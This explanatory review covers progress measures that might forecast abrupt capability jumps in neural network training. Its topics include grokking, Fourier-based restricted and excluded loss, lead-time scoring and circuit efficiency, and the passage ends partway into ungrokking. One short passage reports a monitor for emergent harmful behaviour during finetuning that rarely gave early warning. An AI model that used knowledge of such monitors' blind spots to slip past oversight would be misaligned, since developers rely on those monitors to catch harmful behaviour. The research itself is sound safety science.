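# Mechanistic progress measures as predictors of phase transitions in neural network training

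## What is a phase transition in training, and what would it mean to predict one?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights gradually until the network does a task well, and most of the quantities that engineers watch also change gradually. But a network can show no visible skill at a task for most of a training run and then acquire it within a short stretch. Researchers call an abrupt change in a network's behaviour or internal structure a phase transition, though some write "phase change" or "emergence". "Phase transition" comes from physics but implies no exact physical analogy.

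Researchers have looked inside networks for quantities, called progress measures, that move before the visible change does. A progress measure is mechanistic if it is based on an account of the computation performed by the network's weights and activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input). The hope is that these measures could warn developers of a coming ability in time to test for it or stop the run. It is less clear whether they can do this, since a curve that looks like a warning after the run may have been useless during it.

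### A small training run

One example is addition modulo 97, which works like a clock with 97 hours, so 60 + 50 makes 110, which wraps round to 13. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 such sums. A researcher randomly selects, say, half of them as the training set and holds back the rest as the test set. The network receives each sum as a row of symbols, or tokens, such as "60", "+", "50", "=", and must assign a probability to each of the 97 possible answers. Nothing in the tokens shows that 60 is a number or that it comes after 59, so the network has to learn such relations from the training sums.

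The loss measures how bad those probabilities are, usually as −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the right answer. A network that spreads its guess evenly over the 97 answers has a loss of about 4.57, and one that puts 99% on the right answer has a loss of 0.01. At each training step, the computer calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss on a batch of sums (the gradient) and makes that change. Accuracy is a cruder measure than loss, the share of sums for which the network gave the highest probability to the right answer. A network with perfect accuracy on the training set but about 1% on the test set, no better than guessing, has memorised its examples and learned nothing about addition.

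Most networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer uses attention heads to move information between positions in a sequence of tokens. At each position, a head divides its attention among the current and earlier positions and copies information from them in those proportions. At the "=" sign, a head might put half its attention on "60" and half on "50", bringing the information needed for the sum to that position.

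Software randomly sets the initial weights and usually the order of the examples, and a number called the seed fixes these random choices. Comparing runs that differ only in seed shows how much the timing of a change varies by chance. Researchers also save copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints, so they can later compute any quantity they like at each one. But once they know when a jump happened, they can easily find some quantity that changed before it.

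### Grokking

The standard example of a sudden change comes from tables of this kind. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to fill in the missing entries. It had two layers, four attention heads per layer and about 400,000 weights. Their best-known run used division modulo 97 (3 divided by 2 is 50, because 2 × 50 = 100, which wraps round to 3), with half the table for training. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million steps to reach the same level as training accuracy. They named this delayed jump grokking.

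The test loss in that run rose from about step 100 until about step 100,000, then began to fall. An engineer watching the training and test curves during the rise would have seen a network that had memorised its examples and was getting steadily worse on unseen data, and would have had good reason to stop training.

The network in this run generalised late, but not very quickly. The climb from 100,000 steps to nearly a million took longer than the wait before it, though a logarithmic time axis makes it look abrupt. Power and colleagues had also chosen settings to show how late the jump can come. They left out weight decay, a rule that steadily shrinks the weights, which in their other experiments more than halved the data the network needed compared with most alternatives. The timing was also sensitive to the amount of training data. On a table built from the reorderings of five objects,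 with 25–30% of the table used for training, removing one further percentage point of data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. For one polynomial, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorised the training data but did not generalise within the step budget, even when trained on 95% of the table. Perfect training accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of when the jump will come, or whether it will come at all.

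Grokking is a fairly extreme example of a phase transition, produced in artificial experiments. *Omnigrok* (2022) also reports it on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but in a weaker form and with a somewhat non-standard setup.

### Progress under a flat curve

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) showed that a network can make progress while its training curve is flat. The network's task was to learn a rule called a sparse parity from random strings and their labels. Each string has n bits, each +1 or −1, and its label is the product of the bits at a fixed, hidden set S of k positions. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets. A guess with two of the three positions right agrees with the labels exactly half the time, the same as a guess with none right.

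Many kinds of network still learned the task, and almost all showed the same loss curve, a long plateau followed by a rapid drop. Barak and colleagues had several reasons to reject the obvious explanation, that training searches blindly until it hits on the right set. A blind search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, so some runs should finish almost at once, but none did in a million trials. The time to success also depended heavily on the initial weights and rather little on which random examples the network then saw. This dependence on the initial weights is encouraging for forecasting because it means that much of the timing was settled before the first step.

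A small bias in the gradient drives the progress. Suppose a neuron adds up its inputs with equal weights and switches on when the total is positive. In the simplest version of the task, the push that training gives to weight i is the average of (label × bit i), with inputs that leave the neuron off counted as zero. Multiplying the label by bit i leaves a product of k − 1 bits if position i belongs to S, because bit i cancels, and a product of k + 1 bits if it does not. Each push therefore measures the correlation between the neuron's on-off pattern and a product of bits, which is called a Fourier coefficient. A neuron that follows the majority of its inputs correlates more strongly with the shorter products, provided the string is long enough. With five bits, two of them in S, the push is 3/16 for each of the two relevant weights and −1/16 for each of the other three.

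Barak and colleagues call this difference in size the Fourier gap. For the majority pattern, the gap shrinks as the string grows, roughly as n to the power −(k−1)/2, so in a long string it is much smaller than the noise in any one batch. Its effect adds up over many steps while the loss stays flat. In their plots, the loss began to fall only once the relevant weights had grown larger than all the irrelevant ones.

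They proved only part of this. They proved that the Fourier gap exists at the start of training when all the initial weights have the same size. They also proved that a two-layer network then learns the task, though with batches so large that the right positions stand out after a single step, very unlike the slow training that produces the plateau. They proved that the plateau occurs in an idealised network, which splits the input into k blocks and multiplies together one weighted sum from each. For k of at least 3, the share of the time to success that this network spends at 49% error or worse approaches 100% as the blocks get longer. They only observed that the Fourier gap grows during training, in ten runs of a single neuron with a sine-wave response, and they note that their theory does not account for this growth.

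A forecaster can compute the Fourier gap only if they already know S, which the network has yet to learn. Barak and colleagues also plotted the largest distance that any weight has moved from its starting value, a cruder measure that doesn't require knowing S. It also rises steadily along the plateau.

They define a progress measure as any function of the state of training that is predictive of the time left until success. They acknowledge that this definition is broad. It includes, for example, the step counter of a program that tries every candidate set in a fixed order. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a stricter definition, in which the metric must precede the transition, have a causal link to it and vary more smoothly. A working definition can require only that a progress measure begin to change before the behaviour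 of interest and change more smoothly, leaving the causal link to be tested.

### What a measure can be evidence for

Researchers make claims of very different strength for such measures, often in the same vocabulary. From weakest to strongest:

1. The measure marks the change afterwards. With the whole run in hand, a researcher can use it to say where the change took place.
2. The measure moves at the same time as the behaviour.
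3. The measure moves earlier than the behaviour.
4. The measure lets a researcher say in advance whether the change will come, and when.
5. Altering the mechanism behind the measure moves the change as expected: strengthen it and the change comes sooner, block it and the change comes late or never.

The largest step is from a measure that changes before a transition to one that predicts when the transition will happen. Barak and colleagues showed a quantity that rises during the plateau, but they did not use it to predict when any run would jump. A rising curve could be followed by a jump in a hundred steps or in a hundred thousand. Scientists who study tipping points have had the same difficulty. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, argue that a warning based on a trend can be verified only if it covers a finite period, and that its usefulness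 depends on the consequences of acting on a false warning or missing a true one. They add that extrapolating a trend requires its own assumptions.

Intervention provides the strongest evidence that a measure tracks a cause. But a researcher may know that deleting a component prevents an ability and still be unable to predict when that ability will appear in an unmodified training run.

### Event, lead time and false alarm

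*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) defines the three terms needed to test a forecast about a training run. The event is the first moment at which the run meets a stated criterion for having the ability. The lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and the event. A false alarm is an alarm in a run where the event never occurs.

In an invented example, five training runs differ only in their seed, and a researcher tests each one every 50 steps. The event to predict is the first test at which accuracy on unseen examples reaches 90%. Alarm A goes off when the test loss drops below a fixed level, and alarm B goes off when some quantity inside the network crosses a threshold.

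| Run | Event (step) | Alarm A | Lead of A | Alarm B | Lead of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 3,950 | 50 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4,600 | 4,550 | 50 | 3,700 | 900 |
| 3 | 5,100 | 5,100 | 0 | 4,300 | 800 |
| 4 | 5,900 | 5,850 | 50 | 4,200 | 1,700 |
| 5 | 6,500 | 6,400 | 100 | 5,400 | 1,100 |

Alarm A puts the runs in exactly the right order, for a rank correlation of 1, but it is useless as a forecast. Its median lead is 50 steps, a single test interval, and by then the ability is already emerging. Alarm B swaps runs 3 and 4, which lowers its rank correlation to 0.9, but its median lead is 1,000 steps. Anyone comparing the two by rank correlation alone would choose the wrong alarm. Howe found a similar gap in lead time for the appearance of induction heads (attention heads that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text). A training-loss rule and a measure of an earlier-forming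 component ranked 30 runs equally well, but their median leads were 50 and 975 steps, respectively.

A lead can also be zero or negative. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor meant to detect when a model starts behaving harmfully during further training. In the 24 runs where both the alarm and the behaviour crossed the danger threshold, the alarm crossed first in 4, at the same step in 16 and later in 4. Such a monitor may detect the behaviour well, but it typically gives no advance notice.

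The five invented runs cannot be used to measure false alarms, because the event occurred in all of them. An alarm that sounded at step 1 of every run would have a long lead time but no value. Exposing this flaw requires runs in which the ability never appears. Howe separates several reasons why it might not appear: the run was too short, the network settled into the wrong structure, or the experimenter built the run so that the ability could not form. The reason affects the score, because an alarm in a run that ended too soon may have been right. For example, nobody can tell from Power and colleagues' experiment whether another million steps would have been enough for the network to learn the polynomial it failed on.

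### Jumps that come from the metric

All of this assumes there is a jump to predict. The best-known doubt concerns language models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Three-digit addition is a typical case. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) recounts that accuracy was 1% for a model with 6 billion weights, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

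Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, reply that the scoring rule can create such a jump. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and an answer counts only if all L of its tokens are right. If the tokens are roughly independent, accuracy is about p to the power L. For a ten-token answer, accuracy is under 1% when p is 0.6, 11% when p is 0.8, and 60% when p is 0.95. The number of wrong tokens, about L(1 − p), falls in a straight line as p rises. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic answers by the number of token corrections needed, the sharp rise became smooth. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on a large benchmark appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the right option ranks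 first. In image models, they produced apparent emergence by counting a reconstruction as a success only when its error fell below a cutoff.

Their evidence comes from finished models of different sizes, but the arithmetic applies equally to successive checkpoints of one run. Defining an event by a threshold assigns a single training step to a change that may be gradual. That is harmless for forecasting if the threshold is one that people care about and they fix it beforehand in absolute terms. Howe stopped defining the event as the point where a run reaches half its own best score, because an outlier late in training had shifted the result. A run's best score is also unknown until the run ends. The consequence for mechanistic measures is more serious. Where accuracy jumps while the probability of a correct token climbs steadily, that probability is itself a progress measure, and a forecaster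 can use it without knowing anything about circuits. A mechanistic measure is worth the extra work only where it gives earlier or more reliable notice than a well-chosen continuous score.

Some abrupt changes appear even when the metric neither compounds errors across tokens nor applies a threshold. In Power and colleagues' tables, the answer is a single token (L = 1), so errors cannot compound, and the test loss, which has no threshold, rose for most of the delay before generalization and then fell. In the sparse-parity task, the loss itself stays flat and then drops. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes on addition, using different random seeds, and tested them on numbers longer than any in the training data. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that could do the task and one that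 could not. The groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous error score. They also remained when the researchers reset the last part of a 500-million-weight language model 80 times and retrained it on a mixture that included multiple-choice questions. These results concern where runs end up rather than how fast they change, but they show that whether a model learns a capability can be uncertain even among runs with identical settings.

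Schaeffer and colleagues write that they do not rule out real emergence. Berti and colleagues object that counting token corrections treats 2724 as close to 9724, though the sum is off by 7,000. They agree with Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell that no accuracy curve, smooth or abrupt, can establish whether emergence is real, and that researchers have to find a reorganisation inside the network that explains the behaviour. If an attention head begins to do a job that it did not do before, the rule for scoring answers cannot have caused the change, because that rule is not used to measure the head. But internal measurements can also mislead, since applying a cutoff to an attention pattern can make a gradual change look abrupt. A better check is to remove the supposed mechanism and see whether the behaviour disappears, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition after working out how their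 network uses trigonometry to add.

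## How did Fourier measures reveal progress before grokking?

Nanda and colleagues trained a network until it grokked, worked out how the finished network adds, and then went back through the saved checkpoints to see when each part of that method had appeared. Deriving the measures from the finished network made them very informative, but it is also the main obstacle to using them as forecasts.

Their task was addition modulo 113. They trained on a random 30% of the 12,769 possible sums (about 3,830). The network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads followed by a block of 512 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Training lasted 40,000 epochs and used AdamW, a standard training algorithm, with a weight decay of 1. An epoch is one pass through the training set, which here was also one training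 step. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

### How the network adds

The network literally uses the clock picture. The numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, and adding b to a means starting at a and turning through b's angle, which also handles the wrap-around. The position of a has coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1, consecutive numbers sit next to each other on the circle. With k = 14, each increase of 1 moves 14 places around it.

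The network carries out this rotation at several frequencies in parallel, in four steps:

1. Its first set of weights, the embedding, converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the coordinates of the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
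3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. The output weights also add up these cosines over the frequencies. The total is the logit of c, the score that the network converts into a probability.

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Step 2 is difficult because a network mostly computes weighted sums, and these identities require multiplying one input by another. Two of the attention heads and most of the neurons computed such products approximately. Step 3 is easier because, for any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that can be weights.

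A smaller clock shows the arithmetic. Take addition modulo 7 with a = 3 and b = 5, so that the sum is 8 and the right answer is 1. At frequency 1, cos(3w) = −0.90, sin(3w) = 0.43, cos(5w) = −0.22 and sin(5w) = −0.97. The identities in step 2 give 0.62 and 0.78 for the cosine and sine of the sum. Those are the coordinates of the number 1 on a seven-hour circle, so 8 has already become 1. The candidates then receive these scores at frequencies 1 and 2:

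| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

Frequency 1 alone would give the right answer the highest score, but only by 0.38 over the neighbouring candidates. With both frequencies, the margin is 1.60.

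On a clock with 113 hours, a single frequency separates the correct answer from the closest-scoring wrong ones by a much smaller margin. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one place short of a full turn. Frequency 35 gives the same wrong answer −0.990, so the two scores nearly cancel. Both frequencies give high scores to an answer that is off by 16 (0.994 and 0.961), but a third frequency, 52, gives it a negative score. The network therefore needs several frequencies, but not all of them.

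### The evidence for this account

Any list of numbers can be rewritten as a sum of waves, and the Fourier transform finds the strength of each wave. (Here the Fourier coefficients measure the strength of sines and cosines, whereas in the sparse-parity task they measured correlation with products of bits.) A list of 113 numbers has 56 distinct frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues transformed the embedding, only six of the 56 had appreciable strength, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of those, the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

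The same five key frequencies also appeared in the neurons and the logits. A single key frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons. A sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a+b−c)), one per key frequency and each with one fitted coefficient, explained 95% of the variance in the logits over all input pairs and all candidate answers.

A good fit shows that the trigonometric pattern is present. To show that the network depends on it, the researchers altered the finished network and measured the loss again:

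| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the logits with the fitted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the part of the neurons' output that feeds the key frequencies | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Delete that part and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Guessing evenly among 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.73, so the network does worse than guessing when the trigonometric part is removed. Removing everything else slightly improves its performance. Deleting any one key frequency also raises the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency does no harm. These results are strong evidence for the proposed mechanism because they test both whether it is necessary and whether it is sufficient.

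Four more networks, trained with different seeds, used the same method with three or four key frequencies each, but the frequencies were mostly different. One network used 40, 44 and 53, none of which appeared in the main run. Two-layer networks, networks trained with moduli 53 and 109, and networks trained on other amounts of data also used versions of the method whenever they generalised under weight decay. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) still takes this as the established account and checks it again in networks trained with other learning rules.

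It does not always apply, even to networks trained on addition. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks with a similar structure often learn a different procedure, called Pizza, instead of the Clock procedure described above, and that the procedure they tend to learn switches sharply as the network's width and attention strength vary. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both procedures carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. The low-level details can still matter for a progress measure, since a measure built for one procedure may respond differently to another.

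### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues obtained their two main progress measures by repeating two of the alterations to the finished network at every earlier checkpoint.

To compute restricted loss, they run the checkpoint on all 12,769 pairs and apply a Fourier transform to the table of logits. They keep the constant term and, for each of the five key frequencies, the four products of sines and cosines from the identities in step 2. They set everything else to zero and recompute the loss. This gives the loss that the network would have if it consisted only of the trigonometric circuit. Restricted loss should therefore fall as the circuit forms, even while memorised answers outweigh the circuit's contribution to the real output.

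Excluded loss reverses the operation. The researchers remove only the key frequencies from the logits and compute the loss on the training set. This should hardly affect a network that has memorised its examples, because memorised answers aren't periodic and so spread thinly over thousands of Fourier terms, but a network that gets its training answers from the circuit should do badly. Excluded loss should therefore rise as the network comes to depend on the circuit, and it can do so while the ordinary training loss stays flat.

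They also tracked two simpler quantities. The sum of squared weights measures the overall size of the weights. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly strength is spread across frequencies. It is close to 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 when a few hold almost all the strength. They computed the Gini coefficient for the embedding and for the weights from the neurons to the logits.

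### Three phases

In the main run, these curves divided training into three phases, with boundaries at epochs 1,400, 9,400 and 14,000:

| Quantity | Memorisation (0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | High | Flat | Drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | Falls with the training loss | Rises | Levels off |
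| Sum of squared weights | Rises | Falls smoothly | Falls sharply |
| Gini coefficient | Roughly flat | Rises slowly | Rises sharply |

During memorisation, removing the key frequencies makes little difference, so the network is fitting its training examples without them. Over the next 8,000 epochs, the training and test curves barely change, but the network gradually shifts from memorisation to a circuit that uses those frequencies to produce its training answers. Test accuracy jumps only in the cleanup phase, after most of the circuit has formed.

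The delay arises because the logits are a sum of contributions from the circuit and from the memorised answers, and the memorised part adds noise on unseen pairs. This noise can make the network answer wrongly even when the circuit alone would answer correctly. The researchers checked this by measuring accuracy as well as loss with only the key frequencies kept. At checkpoints before the jump, this restricted network did better than the full one, because removing the noise revealed an ability that the full network's performance did not yet show.

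Weight decay eventually removes the memorised answers. Once the circuit produces the right answers on the training set, the memorised answers contribute little to lowering the loss, but their weights still incur the full penalty for size, so training shrinks them. In a run without weight decay, the network memorised its examples, but excluded loss did not rise and no grokking followed. This is useful negative evidence for the measure, but it comes from one run. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, also produced grokking in some runs when used in place of weight decay.

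The explanation of the trained network is better supported than this explanation of how it developed. Nanda and Lieberum (2022) describe the reverse engineering with confidence in an earlier write-up of the work, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, but call the explanation of training "shakier". Later theories of grokking have revised parts of that explanation. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also find three stages, in a simpler network without attention heads, but they place the boundaries differently, with one stage of memorisation and two of generalisation. The test loss drops sharply in the first generalisation stage, while the weights are still growing.

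### The hindsight problem

At epoch 3,000 of the main run, the test loss was flat but the restricted loss was falling. Calculating the restricted loss requires the network's key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues identified from the finished network. Another seed would have had different frequencies. As published, the restricted and excluded losses therefore show that progress took place during the plateau, but they could not have been calculated during training.

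A further, smaller leak comes from the Fourier transform, which needs the network's output on every pair, including the test pairs. Nanda and Lieberum acknowledge that their version of excluded loss is technically also a function of the test data, and suggest that fitting the waves to the training outputs alone would probably work. Only the network's own outputs leak, not the correct answers. This hardly matters for modular addition, because anyone can list all the inputs, but nobody can do that for a language model.

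In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues mention a partial solution to the problem of the unknown frequencies. Instead of removing the five key frequencies together, one can remove each of the 56 frequencies separately and take the largest resulting loss. This maximum rises if the network has come to rely on any frequency. They report that the curves looked broadly similar. This version uses no information from the end of the run, so a researcher could compute it during training.

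The measure still requires knowing that frequencies are the right thing to remove, which was learned by taking apart a network that had already grokked. The method in the footnote therefore removes the need for hindsight about the particular run, but not about the kind of solution. A developer who has studied one network of a given type could use the measure to monitor the next, but it would not help a developer waiting for an ability that no network has yet shown.

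### Do the Gini coefficient and the weight norm escape it?

The Gini coefficient can be computed from the weights alone, without knowing the key frequencies. It shows that a few frequencies are becoming dominant, but not which ones. It still assumes that Fourier waves are the right way to describe the weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) criticizes an earlier theory of modular addition for assuming that the Fourier description suits the task, and tries instead to derive the waves from statistics of the training data.

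A researcher who does not know a task's structure may choose the wrong waves and see the signal too late to predict grokking. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, trained 60 small transformers on multiplication modulo a prime. Replacing each number with its logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so the natural waves for this task run through the answers in logarithmic order. Sivasankar averaged each neuron's activation over all inputs with the same answer and counted how many neurons shared the same strongest frequency. With the answers in logarithmic order, this count crossed a fixed threshold before grokking in all 20 runs modulo 97. With the same activations but the answers in ordinary numerical order, it did so in three. The fixed threshold somewhat favoured the logarithmic order, but after a correction for this, the logarithmic order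 still usually gave the earlier signal.

The Gini coefficient has two more weaknesses as a warning of grokking. In the main run, it rose mostly during cleanup, when the test loss was already falling. Its level also depends on how the network was trained. In the one-layer networks trained with weight decay and a modulus of 113, the embedding's final Gini coefficient was between 0.62 and 0.80. In networks trained with dropout, it was between 0.19 and 0.26, even though they also answered at least 99.6% of the test pairs correctly. A warning threshold of 0.5 would therefore have missed grokking in the dropout networks, although it would have worked for the first group.

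The weight norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) requires no hindsight, because anyone can compute it at any step, for any task, without a theory of the solution. For the same reason, it is not a mechanistic measure and cannot distinguish a network that is building a circuit from one whose weights are shrinking for some other reason. The norm fell throughout circuit formation for Nanda and colleagues, but for He and colleagues it was still rising as the test loss fell. Researchers could test it for false alarms on runs such as those that Nanda and colleagues trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs, which had not grokked after 40,000 epochs. Other signals that need no circuit raise the same issues and are covered in a separate literature.

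### Finding the frequencies early

If researchers could identify the key frequencies near the start of a run, they could use restricted loss in real time. Several studies suggest that this is partly possible, though in simpler networks without attention heads.

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked which frequencies survive training. The random initial embedding contains all of them at roughly similar strength, and typically three to five remain at the end. Across ten initial embeddings with 50 training runs each, a frequency's initial strength correlated at 0.85 with how often it survived. A frequency almost always survived when the researchers made it much stronger than the rest before training, and rarely survived when they made it much weaker.

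Predicting which frequencies will survive a single run is harder. A simple classifier that used each frequency's initial strength and early growth separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. That figure may overstate the classifier's skill, because most frequencies die. With 29 frequencies and four survivors, for example, always predicting death would be right 86% of the time. Ding and colleagues say that a large initial strength makes survival more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

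He et al. explain why the starting point matters so much. Each neuron in their network begins as a mixture of all frequencies, which grow in parallel. Each frequency grows at a rate that depends on its current size and on how well its phase (the wave's starting position) in the neuron's input weights lines up with its phase in the output weights. Small initial advantages therefore compound until one frequency dominates the neuron. They prove this for small initial weights and for neurons that square their input, which are easier to analyse than the usual kind. The result concerns which frequency dominates a neuron and does not give the epoch at which the whole network will generalise.

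A more direct approach is to read the frequencies off the network as soon as it has memorised its examples. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, did this for networks with one layer of 256 neurons, trained on addition modulo 97. At the first checkpoint with 99% training accuracy, Swaroop extracted each neuron's strongest frequency and its phases, then replaced the weights with perfect waves with those frequencies and phases. The original networks got essentially none of the held-out pairs right at that checkpoint, while the rebuilt ones got 85% right on average over 15 seeds. Applying the same procedure to random weights gave about 1%, which is the level of guessing, so the information must have come from the partly trained network.

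This calculation uses nothing from after memorisation, so it removes hindsight about the run. However, Swaroop supplied the shape of the solution, which consists of perfect waves of equal size. When Swaroop kept the learned sizes and offsets, the rebuilt networks did much worse. The method also fails for some networks. With tanh neurons, whose phases follow a slightly different rule, the rebuilt network did no better than guessing.

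The most important result for forecasting comes from runs in which Swaroop deliberately mislabelled some of the training examples. With 30% of the labels wrong, the original networks never generalised and reached only 0.4% accuracy, yet the networks rebuilt from their memorisation checkpoints scored 68%. With 10% wrong, the rebuilt networks scored 84%, almost the same as with clean labels, while the originals reached 55%. A forecast based on this hidden structure would have predicted grokking in every run, including those where the network never generalised. The structure may well be necessary for grokking, but it is poor evidence that grokking will follow.

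### From progress to a date

The Fourier measures do not predict when grokking will occur. Nanda and colleagues write that they lack "a general notion of criticality", meaning a rule for how far a progress measure must move before the transition, and they leave predicting the timing to future work.

The five runs, which used different seeds, had all finished memorising by about epoch 1,400 but grokked at different times. If the circuit starts to form as soon as memorisation ends, as the three phases imply, the measures begin to move at about the same point in every run, so the start of that movement cannot predict which runs will grok early. A useful predictor would have to use how fast the measures move or what level they reach. Restricted loss is awkward for this purpose because its curve bends just as grokking begins.

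Sivasankar ran the kind of test needed, using the shared-frequency count described above and its counterparts for other mathematical groups. The results are discouraging, though they do not settle whether Nanda's measures can predict when grokking occurs, because these counts differ from restricted loss and cover only one part of the network. Across nine tasks and 178 runs, the step at which a count crossed its threshold had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with the step at which the run grokked. In eight of the nine tasks, the gap between these steps varied more across seeds than the grokking step did, so adding the average gap to the threshold step would have predicted grokking less accurately than using the average grokking step.

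A long lead time did not make a measure a good predictor either. Memorisation came before grokking in all 179 runs that grokked, and its average lead was longer than that of the shared-frequency count. Training accuracy would therefore have beaten the count on lead time, even though it could not distinguish between runs of the same task, which all memorised at the same checkpoint. An earlier version of the paper presented the Fourier signal as a causal precursor of grokking and an early predictor of circuit formation. Sivasankar withdrew both claims after finding that the supposed intervention had never changed the signal.

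Sivasankar suggests that a forecast would have to track the decay of the memorised solution as well as the growth of the general one, and that researchers should judge it by its error on runs not used to build it. This fits the three phases, in which the jump does not come until cleanup. Excluded loss is a natural candidate for tracking the decay, because it measures how well the rest of the network fits the training set without the circuit. However, such measures may not carry over to other tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) applied restricted loss to modular subtraction, where it was far higher than the network's real loss. The network had learned to subtract, but it also relied on frequencies that the usual test did not identify as key.

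## What new predictions came from explaining grokking?

Restricted and excluded loss show how one network came to generalise. An explanation of why networks grok should also predict what will happen in training runs nobody has tried. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed such an explanation, used it to predict two behaviours they believed nobody had reported, and then found both.

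### Efficient and inefficient circuits

Suppose a network contains two circuits that both answer every training example correctly, one by memorising the examples and the other by applying the general rule. Larger logits for the right answers lower the loss, so gradient descent on the loss increases the weights, while weight decay shrinks them. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm. The more efficient circuit lowers the loss more for the same weight norm, so training gradually strengthens it and weakens the other.

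On this account, grokking happens when the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. The researchers illustrated this with a simulation in which two fixed lookup tables stood in for the circuits and training adjusted only how strongly each contributed. The test loss fell late, as in grokking. It never fell when they made the generalising table less efficient, and it fell together with the training loss when training adjusted both tables' contributions at the same speed.

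A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because it has to store every additional example and so needs larger weights to produce the same logits. A generalising circuit that has learned to add can handle new examples without larger weights. Memorising should therefore be more efficient for very small training sets and generalising for large ones, with a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. The strength of weight decay should not affect this critical size, because it penalises both circuits in the same way.

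To test this, they used addition modulo 113 and a one-layer transformer, as Nanda and colleagues had. They trained on random labels to get networks that could only memorise. To get networks that only generalised, they trained on large datasets and checked that over 95% of the size of the logits came from the trigonometric method. The weight norm needed for a given logit rose with dataset size in the memorising networks but stayed level in the generalising ones. Efficiency also varied considerably between seeds, perhaps because some sets of key frequencies need less weight norm for the same logit.

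Their way of measuring each circuit's strength also doesn't require knowing in advance which frequencies the network will keep. They add up the trigonometric part of the logits over all 56 frequencies and treat the remainder as memorisation. In one randomly chosen run, the network had perfect training accuracy by step 200. By about step 1,500, the trigonometric part gave the right answers larger logits than the remainder did, but the test loss began to fall only at step 3,500. This lead of about 2,000 steps is substantial, but it comes from a single run, and the method tends to attribute some of the memorised answers to the trigonometric circuit.

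### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If there is a critical dataset size, a network that has already grokked should lose its ability to generalize when training continues on fewer examples than that. This is surprising because the general solution still fits every remaining example. Varma and colleagues call the effect ungrokking. Networks often forget an old task while learning a new one, but ungrokking involves only removing training examples. The theory also predicts that the loss will set in sharply as the dataset shrinks and that its extent will not depend on the strength of weight decay.

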